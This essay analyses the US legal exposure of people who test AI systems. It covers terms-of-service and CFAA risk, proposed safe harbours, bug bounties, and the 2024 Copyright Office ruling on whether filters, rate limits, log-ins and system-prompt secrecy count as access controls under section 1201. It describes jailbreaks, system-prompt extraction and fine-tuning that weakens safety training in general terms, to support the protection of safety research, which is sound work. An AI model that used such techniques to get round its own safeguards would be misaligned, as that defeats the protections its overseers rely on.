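The terms of service create a further difficulty. *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, an article from the law firm Beck Reed Riden, called it an open question whether a user who breaks those terms by extracting outputs on a large scale is still engaged in lawful reverse engineering. The nearest guide is *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), in which the defendants used a bot to collect more than 43 million insurance quotes from a public website in four days. The Eleventh Circuit held that, although the quotes were public, taking enough of them could amount to taking the secret database behind them.

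Most tests of bias or safety, such as a bias test with paired job applications, reveal very little about how the developer built the model. Extracting a system prompt, recovering training data, or collecting enough outputs to train a copy of the model is riskier.

For people who only send queries, section 1201 looks like a smaller risk than the CFAA. OpenEvidence's DMCA claim against Pathway ended without a ruling. In 2024 the Register recommended against an exemption for trustworthiness research, but she found that several common testing methods probably weren't circumvention. In December 2025 a federal court in New York held, in the copyright litigation against OpenAI, that a crawler doesn't breach the anti-circumvention rules by ignoring robots.txt, a file websites use to ask automated programs to stay away from certain pages (Sookman, 2025).

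### Two promises from the developer

Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers make two separate commitments, because a company that promised not to sue could still close a researcher's account.

Under the legal safe harbour, a developer would give up its DMCA claims against researchers who followed its rules and would treat their work as authorised under the CFAA. It would waive any conflicting terms, but only for that research. If someone else sued the researcher, the developer would make it known that the research was done in good faith. The developer would also promise not to threaten or bring "any legal action", which should include trade secret claims, although the draft does not mention them.

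The protection would cover tests of any system behaviour, including behaviour the usage policy forbids. In return, researchers would have to report vulnerabilities promptly and usually keep the details confidential for up to 90 days. They couldn't disrupt the service or deliberately look at other people's data. If they came across such data by accident, they would have to stop, report it and delete their copies.

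The technical safe harbour concerns accounts. The developer would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalise good-faith researchers, would not limit research because it was against the company's interests, and would reinstate accounts it had closed by mistake. The paper sketches how this might work:

1. The researcher registers the project in advance, giving names, affiliation, account key, topics and timeline.
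2. If the account is flagged, the company looks for a registration. It may suspend an account that has none.
3. If it finds one, it checks whether the researcher belongs to a recognised institution, whether the prompts match the plan, and whether the researcher has broken any disclosure rules.
4. A researcher who is suspended anyway can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, with a decision in about 30 days.

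Alternatively, universities and nonprofits could approve researchers themselves and take responsibility for any misuse of their access keys. The paper suggested starting with the National AI Research Resource, a US government programme that gives researchers computing power and other resources. In social media research, the University of Michigan had already acted as an intermediary for access to Meta's user data.

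More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting a safe harbour in March 2024.

### Company policies in 2024 and now

When Longpre and colleagues surveyed seven AI developers in early 2024, none offered a full legal safe harbour for research on model behaviour. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta offered partial safe harbours, mainly for traditional security research such as finding a way into someone else's account. Anthropic and Meta kept the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Cohere had no safe harbour but allowed adversarial testing if the tester reported the results. Only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney let users appeal penalties. After reading a draft of the paper, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "academic model safety research", although Longpre and colleagues thought the scope was still ambiguous.

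OpenAI has since gone further, at least in what it invites people to report. In March 2026 it opened a public Safety Bug Bounty (OpenAI, 2026), which pays for reports of serious abuse and safety risks even if they aren't security vulnerabilities. According to Infosecurity Magazine, it covers outputs that reveal proprietary information about a model's reasoning, so a researcher can now be paid for a finding similar to what OpenEvidence sued over. But the bounty pays only for certain findings, and it treats general content-policy bypasses differently if they have no clear effect on safety. Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, are also outside the separate policy under which OpenAI catalogues technical vulnerabilities. The company directs people who find them to its safety channels.

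Anthropic's position has changed less. In its bug bounty policy, published on 7 May 2026, Anthropic promises not to sue people who, in its "sole determination", make a good-faith effort to follow the rules. It generally presumes that people who follow the rules are acting in good faith, and later changes to the policy don't affect flaws they have already reported. But the programme covers only infrastructure and code. It excludes jailbreaks and harmful outputs, which Anthropic asks people to report to a separate email address. The student in the stalking example could write to that address but could not be sure that the promise not to sue applied.

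### HackerOne's standard text

On 20 January 2026 HackerOne launched a standard safe harbour for AI research that any of its customers can adopt. A company that adopts the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* (HackerOne, 2026) waives the terms of service that would interfere with good-faith AI research. It also agrees not to sue or report the researcher, "including for bypassing technological measures" that protect the system, which would cover a section 1201 claim.

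The text closely follows the Justice Department's definition of good faith but replaces the reference to a security flaw with "a potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome". Its definition would cover the stalking test and the biased hiring model, but probably not someone who withheld findings until the company paid or who copied a system to build a competing product.

HackerOne advises a company not to decide on its own whether a researcher acted in good faith. The two sides should try to agree and, if they can't, look to best practices and standards. The company also can't withdraw the protection afterwards. These terms are better for researchers than Anthropic's, but HackerOne doesn't name anyone to settle a dispute, so a court might still have to.

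The statement has other gaps. It covers research "reported to us", so a student who published without telling the company might not qualify. It includes no procedure for restoring a suspended account, although the waiver of terms would give the student an argument against suspension. It also doesn't bind third parties, so if a startup made this promise for a chatbot built on another company's model, the model's developer could still act against the student.

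Companies have to opt in to HackerOne's safe harbour for AI research, whereas its older one, for traditional security research, is on by default in new programmes. Anthropic runs its bug bounty through HackerOne, but its May 2026 policy uses Anthropic's own wording. HackerOne says its AI safe harbour is in line with several earlier recommendations, including those of Klyman and colleagues and those in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper on reporting flaws in general-purpose AI.

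### Protection for auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent audits of the leading developers, raises a risk that the other proposals mostly leave out. If an auditor publishes a critical finding and the developer's share price falls, the developer might sue over the finding itself. Auditors usually have much less money than the companies they examine, so they might avoid the riskiest systems.

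The paper recommends a safe harbour against both lawsuits and account suspensions, but warns that it could create a "liability gap". If an auditor carelessly approved a dangerous model and people were hurt, the victims might have nobody to sue, because the auditor would be immune and the developer could cite the audit in its defence. The paper would therefore protect only those who follow established best practices, and would let a court or other body check this after a dispute arose. Developers could offer much of the same protection by contract before any law passed.

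The table compares the main terms, with Anthropic's current policy for contrast.

| Text | Who qualifies | What it covers | Main conditions | Who decides disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues, legal promise | Anyone acting in good faith | Any behaviour of the system | Prompt reporting, privacy, no disruption | A court if necessary, not the company alone |
| Longpre and colleagues, technical promise | In the sketched process, registered researchers at recognised institutions | The same, within the registered plan | The same, plus registration | The company, then ideally an independent reviewer |
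| HackerOne | Anyone acting in good faith | AI systems the adopting company owns or controls | Avoid harm, report to the company | Both sides, guided by best practices |
| *Frontier AI Auditing* | Researchers and auditors | Good-faith testing under disclosed rules | Responsible disclosure, no misuse of sensitive information | Decided after the fact, by a body not yet named |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Security researchers not under US sanctions | Infrastructure and code | Minimal exploitation, no keeping of data | Anthropic |

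### Proposed legislation

Klyman and colleagues asked Congress to create a legal safe harbour by extending the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a proposed law on social media, to generative AI. Section 9 of the bill would have protected research on social media platforms, but they thought it probably did not cover services such as OpenAI's. Their memo does not specify who would qualify or who would settle disputes.

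The memo includes draft wording for a smaller change. Congress had already told the Defense Department to set up a bug bounty for the foundation models it was adopting, but only for security vulnerabilities. The change would add "unsafe model behaviors". This would reward some testers but would not protect people who test commercial systems outside the programme.

Other bills use similar language for a different purpose. California's SB 813, which stalled in 2025, would have set up voluntary panels to test and certify AI systems. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) described a plan that would give legal protection to companies that took part. Outside testers would get none. Obernolte's draft has sections on audits and on whistleblowers, who are insiders. No pending federal bill appears to offer independent AI researchers a general safe harbour.

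An exemption from the Librarian of Congress would still leave researchers without much of the protection they need. Klyman and colleagues supported one in 2024 but acknowledged that it would not be enough by itself, because researchers could still face claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA).

### Access by application

A developer can choose which people to let in, instead of protecting everyone who follows certain rules. OpenAI has a network of outside testers who apply to join. The company commissions their work and decides who does what, and some members work as little as five to ten hours a year, according to CyberScoop. OpenAI also selects applicants for its biology bounty, and those it selects must sign a non-disclosure agreement.

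Such programmes can offer more than an ordinary account does. In 2025 Anthropic let participants test new safety filters on Claude 3.7 Sonnet before their release, and offered up to $25,000 for a "universal" jailbreak, one that worked consistently across many topics. A safe harbour alone would not have given anyone access to an unreleased filter.

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. A hospital laboratory might get Mythos for biology research, while a sociologist who wanted to compare the two versions might not be eligible. Anyone who tried to get around Fable's safeguards would again have to rely on Anthropic's terms.

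The main objection to these programmes is that the developer chooses who takes part. Longpre and colleagues reported a strong impression among researchers that knowing OpenAI employees made it easier to get in, and that some applicants never heard back. They did not measure this, but a company has an obvious reason to prefer testers it trusts, who may be less likely to embarrass it.

### Misuse disguised as research

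Developers have a serious reason to be cautious because someone who wants instructions for making a weapon can claim to be testing whether the model will give them. Longpre and colleagues answer that their legal safe harbour bases protection on what people do. If the person used the instructions or sold the jailbreak, a court could find that they had not met the conditions. The threat of a lawsuit was also unlikely to deter such a person much in the first place.

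This answer works less well for the technical safe harbour. A court can review the evidence months later, but the company has to decide whether to suspend the account while the model may still be producing dangerous answers. Advance registration would help because the company could check suspicious prompts against a named person's research plan.

It would also exclude some useful researchers. Southen, the artist whose suspensions the paper describes, is listed on it without an institutional affiliation, and so might have failed its own test for keeping an account. The developer also learns from registration what a researcher is looking for. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors work where the company can't observe or influence their tests, so that it can't prepare for them.

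The benefit of safety testing plausibly outweighs its risk in most cases, because a developer can fix only the flaws it knows about. But if a researcher finds a reliable way to get weapon instructions from a model, that method could leak even if the researcher follows every rule. Klyman and colleagues therefore went too far in claiming that safety testing "does not entail additional safety risks", since foreign adversaries would find the same flaws anyway. Longpre and colleagues accepted that the trade-off needed more evidence, and that developers would also worry about their intellectual property and sensitive data.

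Some of the resistance is ordinary legal caution. Klyman and colleagues wrote in 2024 that company lawyers were reluctant to make a promise that no law required, and that several companies had said they would not change their policies until the government made them do so.

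## Whether the restrictions on an AI system are access controls at all

In early 2024, some of the researchers who were asking AI companies for a safe harbour also asked the Copyright Office for an exemption from section 1201. Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights, recommended against it that October. She agreed that the research was valuable and thought copyright law probably allowed it, but she concluded that section 1201 wasn't preventing it, so an exemption would change very little. The Librarian adopted her recommendation in full, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024).

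### The 2024 petition

An individual, Jonathan Weiss, filed the petition. He wanted researchers to be able to bypass access controls on generative AI models "solely for the purpose of researching biases", and to share their methods as well as their results. He also wanted measures to stop people misusing the exemption, but he proposed no wording for the rule.

Three supporters of the exemption argued that it should also cover research on other harmful outputs, such as sexual imagery and copyright infringement. They were HackerOne, the policy firm OpenPolicy, and the Hacking Policy Council, which campaigns for legal protection for people who look for flaws in software. The Council's draft covered any computer program on a device "on which an AI system operates", whether or not the AI generated anything, and gave the purpose as "AI alignment research". A group of academics including Kevin Klyman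 preferred the word "trustworthiness" to "alignment" because they considered it broader and more common, and the Council changed its draft. Weiss endorsed the wider version but did not speak at the hearing.

The supporters wanted a separate exemption because the existing one for security research might not cover research on a model that discriminates but has no security flaw. The headline of IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) obscures this difference by calling the proposal a security research exemption.

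John Lynch, who ran the Justice Department's computer crime section, wrote a letter on 15 April 2024, and Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, wrote one on 24 May. Both letters stressed the value of research into the trustworthiness and safety of AI, according to the U.S. Copyright Office. Barnabi covered Warner's support for Virginia local news in *Researchers, Sen. Warner encourage inclusion of AI in digital copyright legislation*. Perlmutter accepted that the research was valuable, but this did not decide the case.

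ACT, a trade association for app developers, opposed the petition. So did Joint Creators and the bodies that license DVD and Blu-ray encryption. No AI developer filed an opposition in its own name.

The opponents thought the proposal was far too broad. Manufacturers were already building AI into disc players, so the licensing bodies worried that an exemption for AI research could unlock films. Joint Creators called the petition a "back-door mechanism to create new law" while Congress and federal agencies were still working out how to govern AI. The opponents also complained that the supporters had not said which access controls they needed to bypass, or how.

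The most damaging objection was about contracts. At the U.S. Copyright Office's hearing on 17 April, Steven Englund, speaking for Joint Creators, argued that if researchers were abandoning projects for fear of breaking a service's terms, an exemption would not help them. The Office, he said, "can't immunize researchers from terms of service violations and contract liability" (*Section 1201 Public Hearing Class 4*, 2024).

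### The class the Register considered

Perlmutter first revised the proposal to match the evidence. Her version covered good-faith trustworthiness research on programs that are components of generative AI systems, where the researcher accesses the system as an online service. In practice, that meant hosted models and the software around them.

The Register of Copyrights kept the proposed exemption's broad purpose because the studies in the record used similar methods to look for many kinds of bad output. Shen and colleagues, for example, tested thirteen categories from OpenAI's usage policy, from hate speech to financial advice, using nearly the same methods for each. She left out AI that doesn't generate content, because the supporters gave no specific example of section 1201 hindering research on it.

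She also left out phones, televisions and other devices that run AI themselves, as well as models that researchers run on their own computers. The supporters cited research on open-weight models but no case of anyone obstructing it. In fact, the safe harbour paper by Longpre and colleagues, which the academics had submitted, said outside researchers focused on Meta's models because they could run them locally without losing an account.

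The supporters' draft was also flawed because it applied only to lawfully acquired devices, or to computers whose owner or operator had authorised the research. The operator of a hosted model is usually its provider, and a researcher with the provider's permission doesn't need an exemption. Perlmutter therefore considered research without that permission, which was the subject of the evidence.

### What a user of a hosted model reaches

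Section 1201 protects access to copyrighted works, so it matters what a researcher gains access to by bypassing a restriction. A hosted model sits behind several other programs, which display the chat window, add hidden text to the user's prompt, filter inputs and outputs, and track each customer's usage. Perlmutter thought copyright probably protected at least some of these programs.

Perlmutter was much less sure that users ever reach the copyrighted programs. A lecturer who decrypts a DVD gets the film, but a researcher who gets a chatbot to give a forbidden answer has only a paragraph of text and no more of the chatbot's software than before. The DVD and Blu-ray licensing bodies argued that defeating a safeguard therefore gives no "more or less access to the underlying copyrighted work". Perlmutter called the record on this point thin. It wasn't clear which programs the restrictions guarded,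 whether each had its own copyright, or whether researchers touched them at all. In some systems a separate program passes messages between the user and the model, so the user never deals with the model directly.

She left these questions open because she could decide the petition without them.

### Copyright in model weights

Perlmutter also noted that nobody had settled whether copyright protects generative AI models themselves. The question still seems to be open in the United States.

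The Copyright Act defines a computer program as a set of statements or instructions used in a computer to bring about a certain result. The code that runs a model clearly fits. The weights are harder to classify, since they are billions of numbers that nobody wrote. A developer can argue that the weights are instructions to the computer, much as compiled software is. Courts protect compiled software even though people can't easily read it.

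The main argument against copyright protection for model weights is that copyright requires a human author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court upheld the Copyright Office's refusal to register a picture whose owner had named a machine as its only author. People make many choices when they train a model, including what data to use and how to arrange the network, but an optimisation procedure sets the individual weights, and copyright doesn't protect procedures. The expense of training doesn't help either, because the Supreme Court held in *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991) that hard work alone does not earn copyright. A developer would have to show that its employees' creative choices are visible in the weights themselves, which looks difficult.

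Courts in Europe have instead considered whether a model's weights contain copies of the works it learned from. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained song lyrics they had memorised. The same month the High Court in London held that Stability AI's image generator was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs, because the model did not store them. These cases concern other people's copyright and don't give the developer any copyright of its own.

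If copyright doesn't protect weights, decrypting a file that contains only weights would not violate section 1201. This may matter less in practice, because developers usually distribute weights together with code, and a lock on the whole package also controls access to the code.

### Probably fair use

Perlmutter then asked whether the research was likely to be noninfringing. Petitioners who wanted remote access to old games had failed at this stage. The AI researchers passed, on the assumption that their work involved any copying that needed a legal justification.

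All four fair use factors favoured the researchers. Their research produces information about how an AI system behaves, which is very different from the system itself. Most of the software involved is functional. The researchers said they would need to reproduce only small portions of it, and the opponents didn't respond on this point. A paper about a chatbot's biases would not replace the chatbot, and the product might become more valuable if the developer used the findings to fix the flaws.

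The opponents' concerns about piracy were mostly about films, and those concerns no longer applied once Perlmutter limited the class to hosted models. This part of her reasoning would help anyone who later filed a better petition, because fair use is often the hardest part of the test.

### Log-ins

The supporters had named three kinds of restriction: account log-ins, rate limits and safeguards on outputs. For each one, Perlmutter asked whether it controls access as the statute defines it, by requiring a person to apply some information, process or treatment with the owner's authority. She also asked whether researchers circumvent it.

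A log-in controls access because the user has to supply information, either a password or an access key. Perlmutter called log-ins a paradigmatic example of an access control.

The researchers in the record used valid credentials. Some opened new accounts after being banned, or used their accounts for tests that the terms forbade. Most district courts that have considered the question say that using a valid password is not circumvention, even if the user had no permission to use it. The leading case is *I.M.S. v. Berkshire* (2004), in which a company allegedly got into a competitor's online service with a password that the competitor had issued to someone else. The court held that the company had not bypassed the password system in its "gatekeeping capacity". The system had worked as intended by admitting a user who entered a valid password.

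Courts have disagreed. In *Actuate v. IBM* (2010), a federal court in northern California allowed a section 1201 claim over the unauthorised use of passwords. That district includes San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, so a researcher there can't assume the question is settled.

Perlmutter added in a footnote that she was not endorsing researchers who open new accounts after a ban, which may still expose them to other claims.

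### Rate limits

A rate limit restricts how many queries a customer can send in a given time. A bias test with a thousand pairs of job applications could easily exceed that limit.

Perlmutter thought that rate limits don't control access, because they require the user to hold back rather than to supply anything. A customer who sends one query a minute may never notice the limit. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA, 2024) agreed with this conclusion, reasoning that a rate limit takes effect only after the user has gained access.

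One method the supporters described for dealing with the rate limits amounted to waiting longer between queries, which OpenAI's own documentation recommends. It would be strange to treat that as bypassing an access control.

Perlmutter relied on *CouponCabin v. Savings.com* (2016) for another method. A coupon website had blocked all traffic from certain cloud computing companies and internet providers, then sued competitors who still reached it. The court rejected the section 1201 claim because the block left the site open to anyone who connected another way.

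### Safeguards on outputs

The supporters used "safeguards" to mean the measures that stop a model from giving harmful answers. Perlmutter sorted these into separate filters that check the user's prompt or the model's answer, hidden instructions added to the prompt, and the effects of further training, which makes the model itself less likely to produce objectionable text.

She found that none of these controlled access, because an ordinary user doesn't have to apply any special information to get an answer. An almost unlimited variety of prompts will pass the filters and produce a result the provider doesn't object to.

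The boundary between permitted and forbidden prompts was also unclear. According to one study in the record, OpenAI's filters missed 60 percent of phishing-related content even when nobody was trying to evade them. In a test on 200 requests, Nvidia's filtering toolkit, NeMo Guardrails, blocked 97 to 99 percent of the harmful ones but also 2 to 5 percent of the helpful ones.

These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because a measure can count as an access control even if it is easy to defeat, as the court held for DVD encryption in 2000. The lack of a key is a better reason to doubt that safeguards are access controls. A DVD player can decrypt a disc because its manufacturer has a licence. A safeguard usually has no equivalent, because the model is supposed to refuse the request whoever makes it.

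A log-in that admits only approved customers, such as those who may use Claude Mythos 5.2, is an access control. But the safeguards on the general version, Claude Fable 5.2, have no key. Someone who got a forbidden answer out of Fable also wouldn't have reached a different copyrighted model, because both versions use the same model.

Perlmutter also doubted that the researchers' methods were circumvention, even if safeguards did control access. Most of the studies relied on carefully worded prompts. The system processes these like any others, so they may defeat the purpose of a safeguard without disabling it. She acknowledged that one technique in the record came closer to traditional circumvention, but she wasn't convinced that it qualified.

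She reached the same view about retraining a model through a provider's own service. The academics had cited research showing that this can weaken a model's safety training even when the customer doesn't intend it, which makes the training hard to describe as an access control.

### The dispute over hidden instructions

NTIA agreed with almost all of this but supported an exemption, because it thought one kind of prompt did violate section 1201. Developers often train a model not to reveal its system prompt, and NTIA believed a researcher who got the model to reveal it anyway would be circumventing an access control.

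A system prompt is a better candidate than the others because it is a text, and a long one may well be original enough for copyright. The researcher would also obtain the work itself, as the lecturer does with the film. OpenEvidence's suit against Pathway, which ended without a ruling, was about this kind of text.

Perlmutter answered only briefly that such prompting, as the record described it, was unlikely to be circumvention. The lack of a key supports her view here too, since no password would unlock a text that a model has been trained never to disclose. But the developer's staff can read the system prompt after logging in to the company's servers, and a court might see the model's refusal as part of the same protection. A researcher who plans to extract and publish a system prompt has more reason to worry about section 1201 than one who tests for bias.

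### What stops the research

The U.S. Copyright Office said that even if section 1201 applied, supporters of the exemption had to show that, without the ban, they could lawfully access the models and programs they needed.

Most of their complaints had nothing to do with the ban. Providers suspended accounts and refused to sell extra usage. They changed or withdrew a model during a study, or stopped showing how likely the model had been to choose other words. Some didn't say which model was answering. Providers can do all of this because the models run on their own servers, and an exemption wouldn't stop them.

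The evidence about individual projects supported the same conclusion. In *MasterKey*, a study of chatbot safeguards, Deng and colleagues left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of their main experiment and could run only a smaller test on it, because Ernie worked best in Chinese and Baidu suspended accounts after repeated failed attempts. But they did not say that they would have got around the suspensions if the law had allowed it, and they tested chatbots from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google without reporting any trouble.

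Reid Southen's work on Midjourney was the other main example. Despite the bans, he opened new accounts and completed the project. Perlmutter found no sign that Midjourney had threatened him with a section 1201 claim. She noted that the researchers gave no source for their statement that the bans had cost hundreds of dollars, and did not compare that sum with an ordinary research budget.

The supporters said that fear of section 1201 discouraged people from starting such projects. Perlmutter wanted at least one concrete example, though she did not insist on lawsuits or threatening letters as proof. The safe harbour paper, which the Hacking Policy Council cited for this claim, didn't name a project that anyone had dropped because of section 1201. It noted that security researchers had once needed an exemption, and that someone had petitioned for one on AI bias. Perlmutter replied that a petition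 can't be evidence for itself.

Her demand for examples was somewhat hard on the researchers, since a project that never started leaves little evidence. NTIA gave more weight to the academics' statements. It also argued that a researcher might accept the risk of breaking a provider's terms but not the heavier penalties of section 1201. That is plausible, since Southen put up with several bans, while a court can award between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention. If every prompt counted separately, a thousand prompts could cost at least $200,000. But this supports an exemption only if prompting is circumvention, which NTIA thought was true only of system prompts.

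Perlmutter also found that the statutory factors did not favor an exemption. She counted the first three against it because it would not make more works available for education or research. She considered the effect on the market neutral. Under the last factor, she worried that an exemption might do harm by implying that similar research outside its terms was illegal.

Supporters took some comfort from this reasoning. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* called the grounds for the refusal "actually good news", because the Office had said that common research techniques do not by themselves violate section 1201. Cohen called the decision a partial victory. Courts don't have to follow the Register, and her findings rested on a thin record, but a researcher who faced a section 1201 claim over ordinary prompting could cite them as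 an expert reading of the statute.

### Court rulings since 2024

The clearest later ruling, the December 2025 decision on robots.txt, supports her. The judge dismissed a claim against OpenAI by Ziff Davis, a publisher of technology and gaming news, and compared robots.txt to a "keep off the grass" sign because it states the owner's wishes but doesn't stop a crawler from entering. The same reasoning would apply to a usage policy that forbids certain prompts. It applies less directly to a safeguard, because a safeguard does stop some answers.

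In *Cordova v. Huneault*, in early 2026, a federal magistrate judge in California allowed a section 1201 claim against a YouTuber who had allegedly used software to download another person's videos. Anyone could watch the videos for free, but YouTube used a technical measure to prevent people from downloading the files, and the judge thought this measure could be an access control. A measure can therefore control access to a file even if the public is free to use the work in another way. Hosted AI models are similar because customers may query them but can't download the weights.

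In a December 2025 lawsuit against SerpApi, a company that sells search results, Google said that it sends a test to browsers it doesn't recognise and returns results only if the browser responds correctly. It accused SerpApi of faking the responses. A browser has to supply information to pass such a test, so the test looks much more like an access control than an ordinary rate limit does. An AI provider could use one to keep out automated research tools, and Perlmutter's findings on rate limits would then be of little use to the researchers.

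None of these cases is about prompts. They do not undermine her view of ordinary testing, but they suggest that a provider could bring more of that testing under section 1201 by redesigning its defences.

### Breaking in, and models on a researcher's own device

Perlmutter did not consider every way of inspecting an AI system, and her reasoning leads to quite different results in the cases she left open.

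Perlmutter said that section 1201, along with other laws, could apply if a researcher broke into a provider's authentication system without valid credentials. An exemption would lift one of the bans that the researcher had broken, but she made it fairly clear that she would be reluctant to recommend one. Earlier exemptions were for works and devices that people had lawfully acquired or could lawfully access, and extending them to other people's servers would be a "dramatic expansion". She would have to consider the risk of abuse and the cost of running many unauthorised queries, which might make it harder for companies to offer free or cheap services.

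Weights on a provider's server may be protected by encryption and passwords that meet the statutory definition of an access control, but a researcher has no copy to decrypt and no right to enter the server to get one.

An encrypted model on a device that the researcher owns is much closer to the archival cases. For example, a phone might use a small AI model to summarise messages, with the model file encrypted by the manufacturer and decrypted only when the phone runs the model. A researcher could learn a good deal about whether the summaries distort messages written in dialect by testing the phone from the outside. To find out what causes any distortion, the researcher might need to study the weights, which would mean decrypting the file.

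The statute lists decrypting a work without the owner's authority as an example of circumvention. Here the researcher has lawfully bought a copy, and the manufacturer cannot stop the research by closing an account. The ban could therefore be the real obstacle, as it was for the archive with a novelist's word processor. Copyright in the weights would still be uncertain, but the file would probably also include code.

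Perlmutter excluded devices because the exemption's supporters had offered no evidence about them, not because she thought the ban was harmless there. A laboratory could answer most of her objections with a petition that named a specific phone, the encrypted model on it and a study the laboratory had dropped on legal advice. She would still have to reconsider whether the use was fair, because copying a complete set of weights is very different from sending prompts.

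Such an exemption would cover only models small enough to run on devices that people own. It would exclude the most capable models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which run on remote servers and which outside researchers most want to inspect.

### AI research in the 2026 round

In 2024 Perlmutter invited the researchers to return in the next round if they could show that section 1201 was harming their work. She also suggested that Congress might wish to act and that other agencies might have better powers.

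It is unclear whether anyone accepted the invitation. The U.S. Copyright Office's summary of the round names only one of the ten proposed classes, Class 8, on software repair. If another class covers AI research, its supporters can use Perlmutter's findings on fair use, but they will need an example of research that section 1201 itself prevented, which the 2024 petition lacked.

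## Where the preservation argument fails for a live model

Most premises of the archives' argument for an exemption are false or hard to prove for a model in service today, although the argument works well for an old word processor. A research group planning a new petition might want to borrow it because archives have usually passed, for preservation itself, the same legal test that AI researchers failed in 2024.

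### The archives' argument and a version for inspectors

The conditions of the archival exemptions, and the Register's reasons for them, amount to roughly this argument:

1. The institution lawfully holds a copy of the work.
2. The work is no longer on the market.
3. Unless the institution bypasses the lock, the work will be lost.
4. The institution's use is lawful and displaces no sales.
5. The institution is a trustworthy custodian, so unlocked copies won't leak.

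The conclusion is that the institution should be free to bypass the lock. All five premises hold for the university archive with the novelist's papers. It owns the disk with the 1988 word processor, the publisher stopped selling the program long ago, and the disk is decaying. Opening the drafts costs the publisher nothing, and the archive has reasonable security.

An argument for inspecting a live model, put as favourably as possible, would go like this:

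1. The researcher has lawful access to the model.
2. The developer doesn't sell the kind of access the research needs.
3. Unless the researcher bypasses the lock, people will keep relying on a model whose dangers outsiders can't assess.
4. The research is lawful and displaces no sales.
5. The researcher is a trustworthy custodian, so the model won't leak.

This version already differs from the archival case in some large ways. It requires lawful access instead of a lawful copy, treats a product that the developer won't sell like one that the publisher has abandoned, and addresses ignorance about a risk instead of the loss of a work.

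### No copy to unlock

A hosted model and its access controls stay on the provider's computers, and the customer receives only answers. Archives have the same problem with online games, because they rarely hold the publisher's server code. But an archive at least has the player's copy of the game, including its artwork and sound, while a chatbot's customer has only a web page with a text box.

Lawful access to a model's answers doesn't give an inspector a claim to the model's internals, just as buying a meal doesn't give a customer a claim to the restaurant's recipes.

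Researchers could object that this lets developers escape inspection by keeping their software on servers. That may be a good reason for Congress to act, but the objection carries little weight in the exemption procedure. The U.S. Copyright Office cites a congressional report under which harm from "marketplace trends" or "other technological developments" doesn't count toward an exemption. The move from selling programs on disks to running them on servers looks like both.

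### A model that is on sale, or never was

Under the archival exemption, an archive is expected to buy a program if the publisher still sells it. An AI researcher can reply that nobody can buy what the research needs. An ordinary account gives the researcher a model's answers, but providers of hosted models generally don't sell the weights. The film exemption seems to offer some support for this reply, since it lets an institution copy a damaged disc when it can't get a replacement on fair terms.

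Discontinued software and hosted models are unavailable for opposite reasons. The publisher of a 1988 word processor no longer expects to earn anything from it, while the developer of a hosted model keeps the weights to itself because they are so valuable. In 2021 the Register allowed remote access to discontinued software partly because she thought the market for it was limited, which she could not say about a model with millions of paying users.

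Some live models have never been on sale. A developer may use a new model internally for months to write code or run experiments before deciding whether to release it. The archival exemptions cover works that are "no longer" reasonably available, which implies that they once were.

Copyright law also protects unpublished works more strongly. In *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985), the Supreme Court held that a magazine had gone beyond fair use by printing a few hundred words from Gerald Ford's unpublished memoirs. Congress later made clear that unpublished status doesn't by itself rule out fair use. Inspectors could also reasonably argue that they want to study the model, not publish it before the developer does, but they would still need a lawful way to access it.

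### Ignorance instead of loss

The preservation argument is that nobody can study a program after its last working copy decays. But any harm from an uninspected live model happens while the model is in use. Suppose a hospital uses a model to sort patients' messages by urgency, and the model underrates chest pain when the patient writes in broken English. If researchers discover this three years later from a preserved copy, the finding may be useful to historians of medicine, but it won't help the patients whose messages were ranked too low.

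The law can take this kind of harm into account, because one of the statutory factors is the ban's effect on research, but the harm is hard to prove. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, petitioners must show "distinct, verifiable and measurable impacts", and "mere inconveniences" are not enough. Evidence of future harm must be "highly specific, strong and persuasive".

An archive can meet this standard by producing a disk that no longer loads, but a researcher who can't get into a model doesn't know what an inspection would have found. The best substitute would probably be findings from open-weight models, where access to the internals revealed a danger that queries had missed. These findings would show that internal access is useful, but not that section 1201 had kept anyone from finding a similar danger in a hosted model.

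A single example may also be too little evidence to win an exemption. In the round that ended in 2024, Ken Austin asked for an exemption for people whose games no longer ran because their locks were incompatible with modern operating systems. His petition mentioned one game, which wouldn't run on Windows 10. Nobody filed initial comments in support, and the Register said the record was too thin for her to tell whether the harm was measurable.

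### Fourteen months from petition to rule

Even a successful petition takes more than a year to take effect. Petitions for the current round were due on 24 August 2026, and the U.S. Copyright Office expects the exemptions to start in October 2027, about fourteen months later. In the previous round, which took just as long, petitions were due on 25 August 2023 and the final rule (U.S. Copyright Office, 2024) took effect on 28 October 2024.

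An archive can usually live with this. A disk that has survived since 1988 will probably survive until next year.

AI developers replace their models much faster. In the fourteen months to early December 2026, Anthropic released at least three frontier models: Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and the model behind Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. The count leaves out smaller models and anything released between February and November. At that pace, a researcher who petitioned in August 2026 about Anthropic's best model would see at least three newer ones before the rule took effect. Fable 5.2 came out 77 days after the petition deadline, when supporters of new exemptions still had four weeks to file their first comments.

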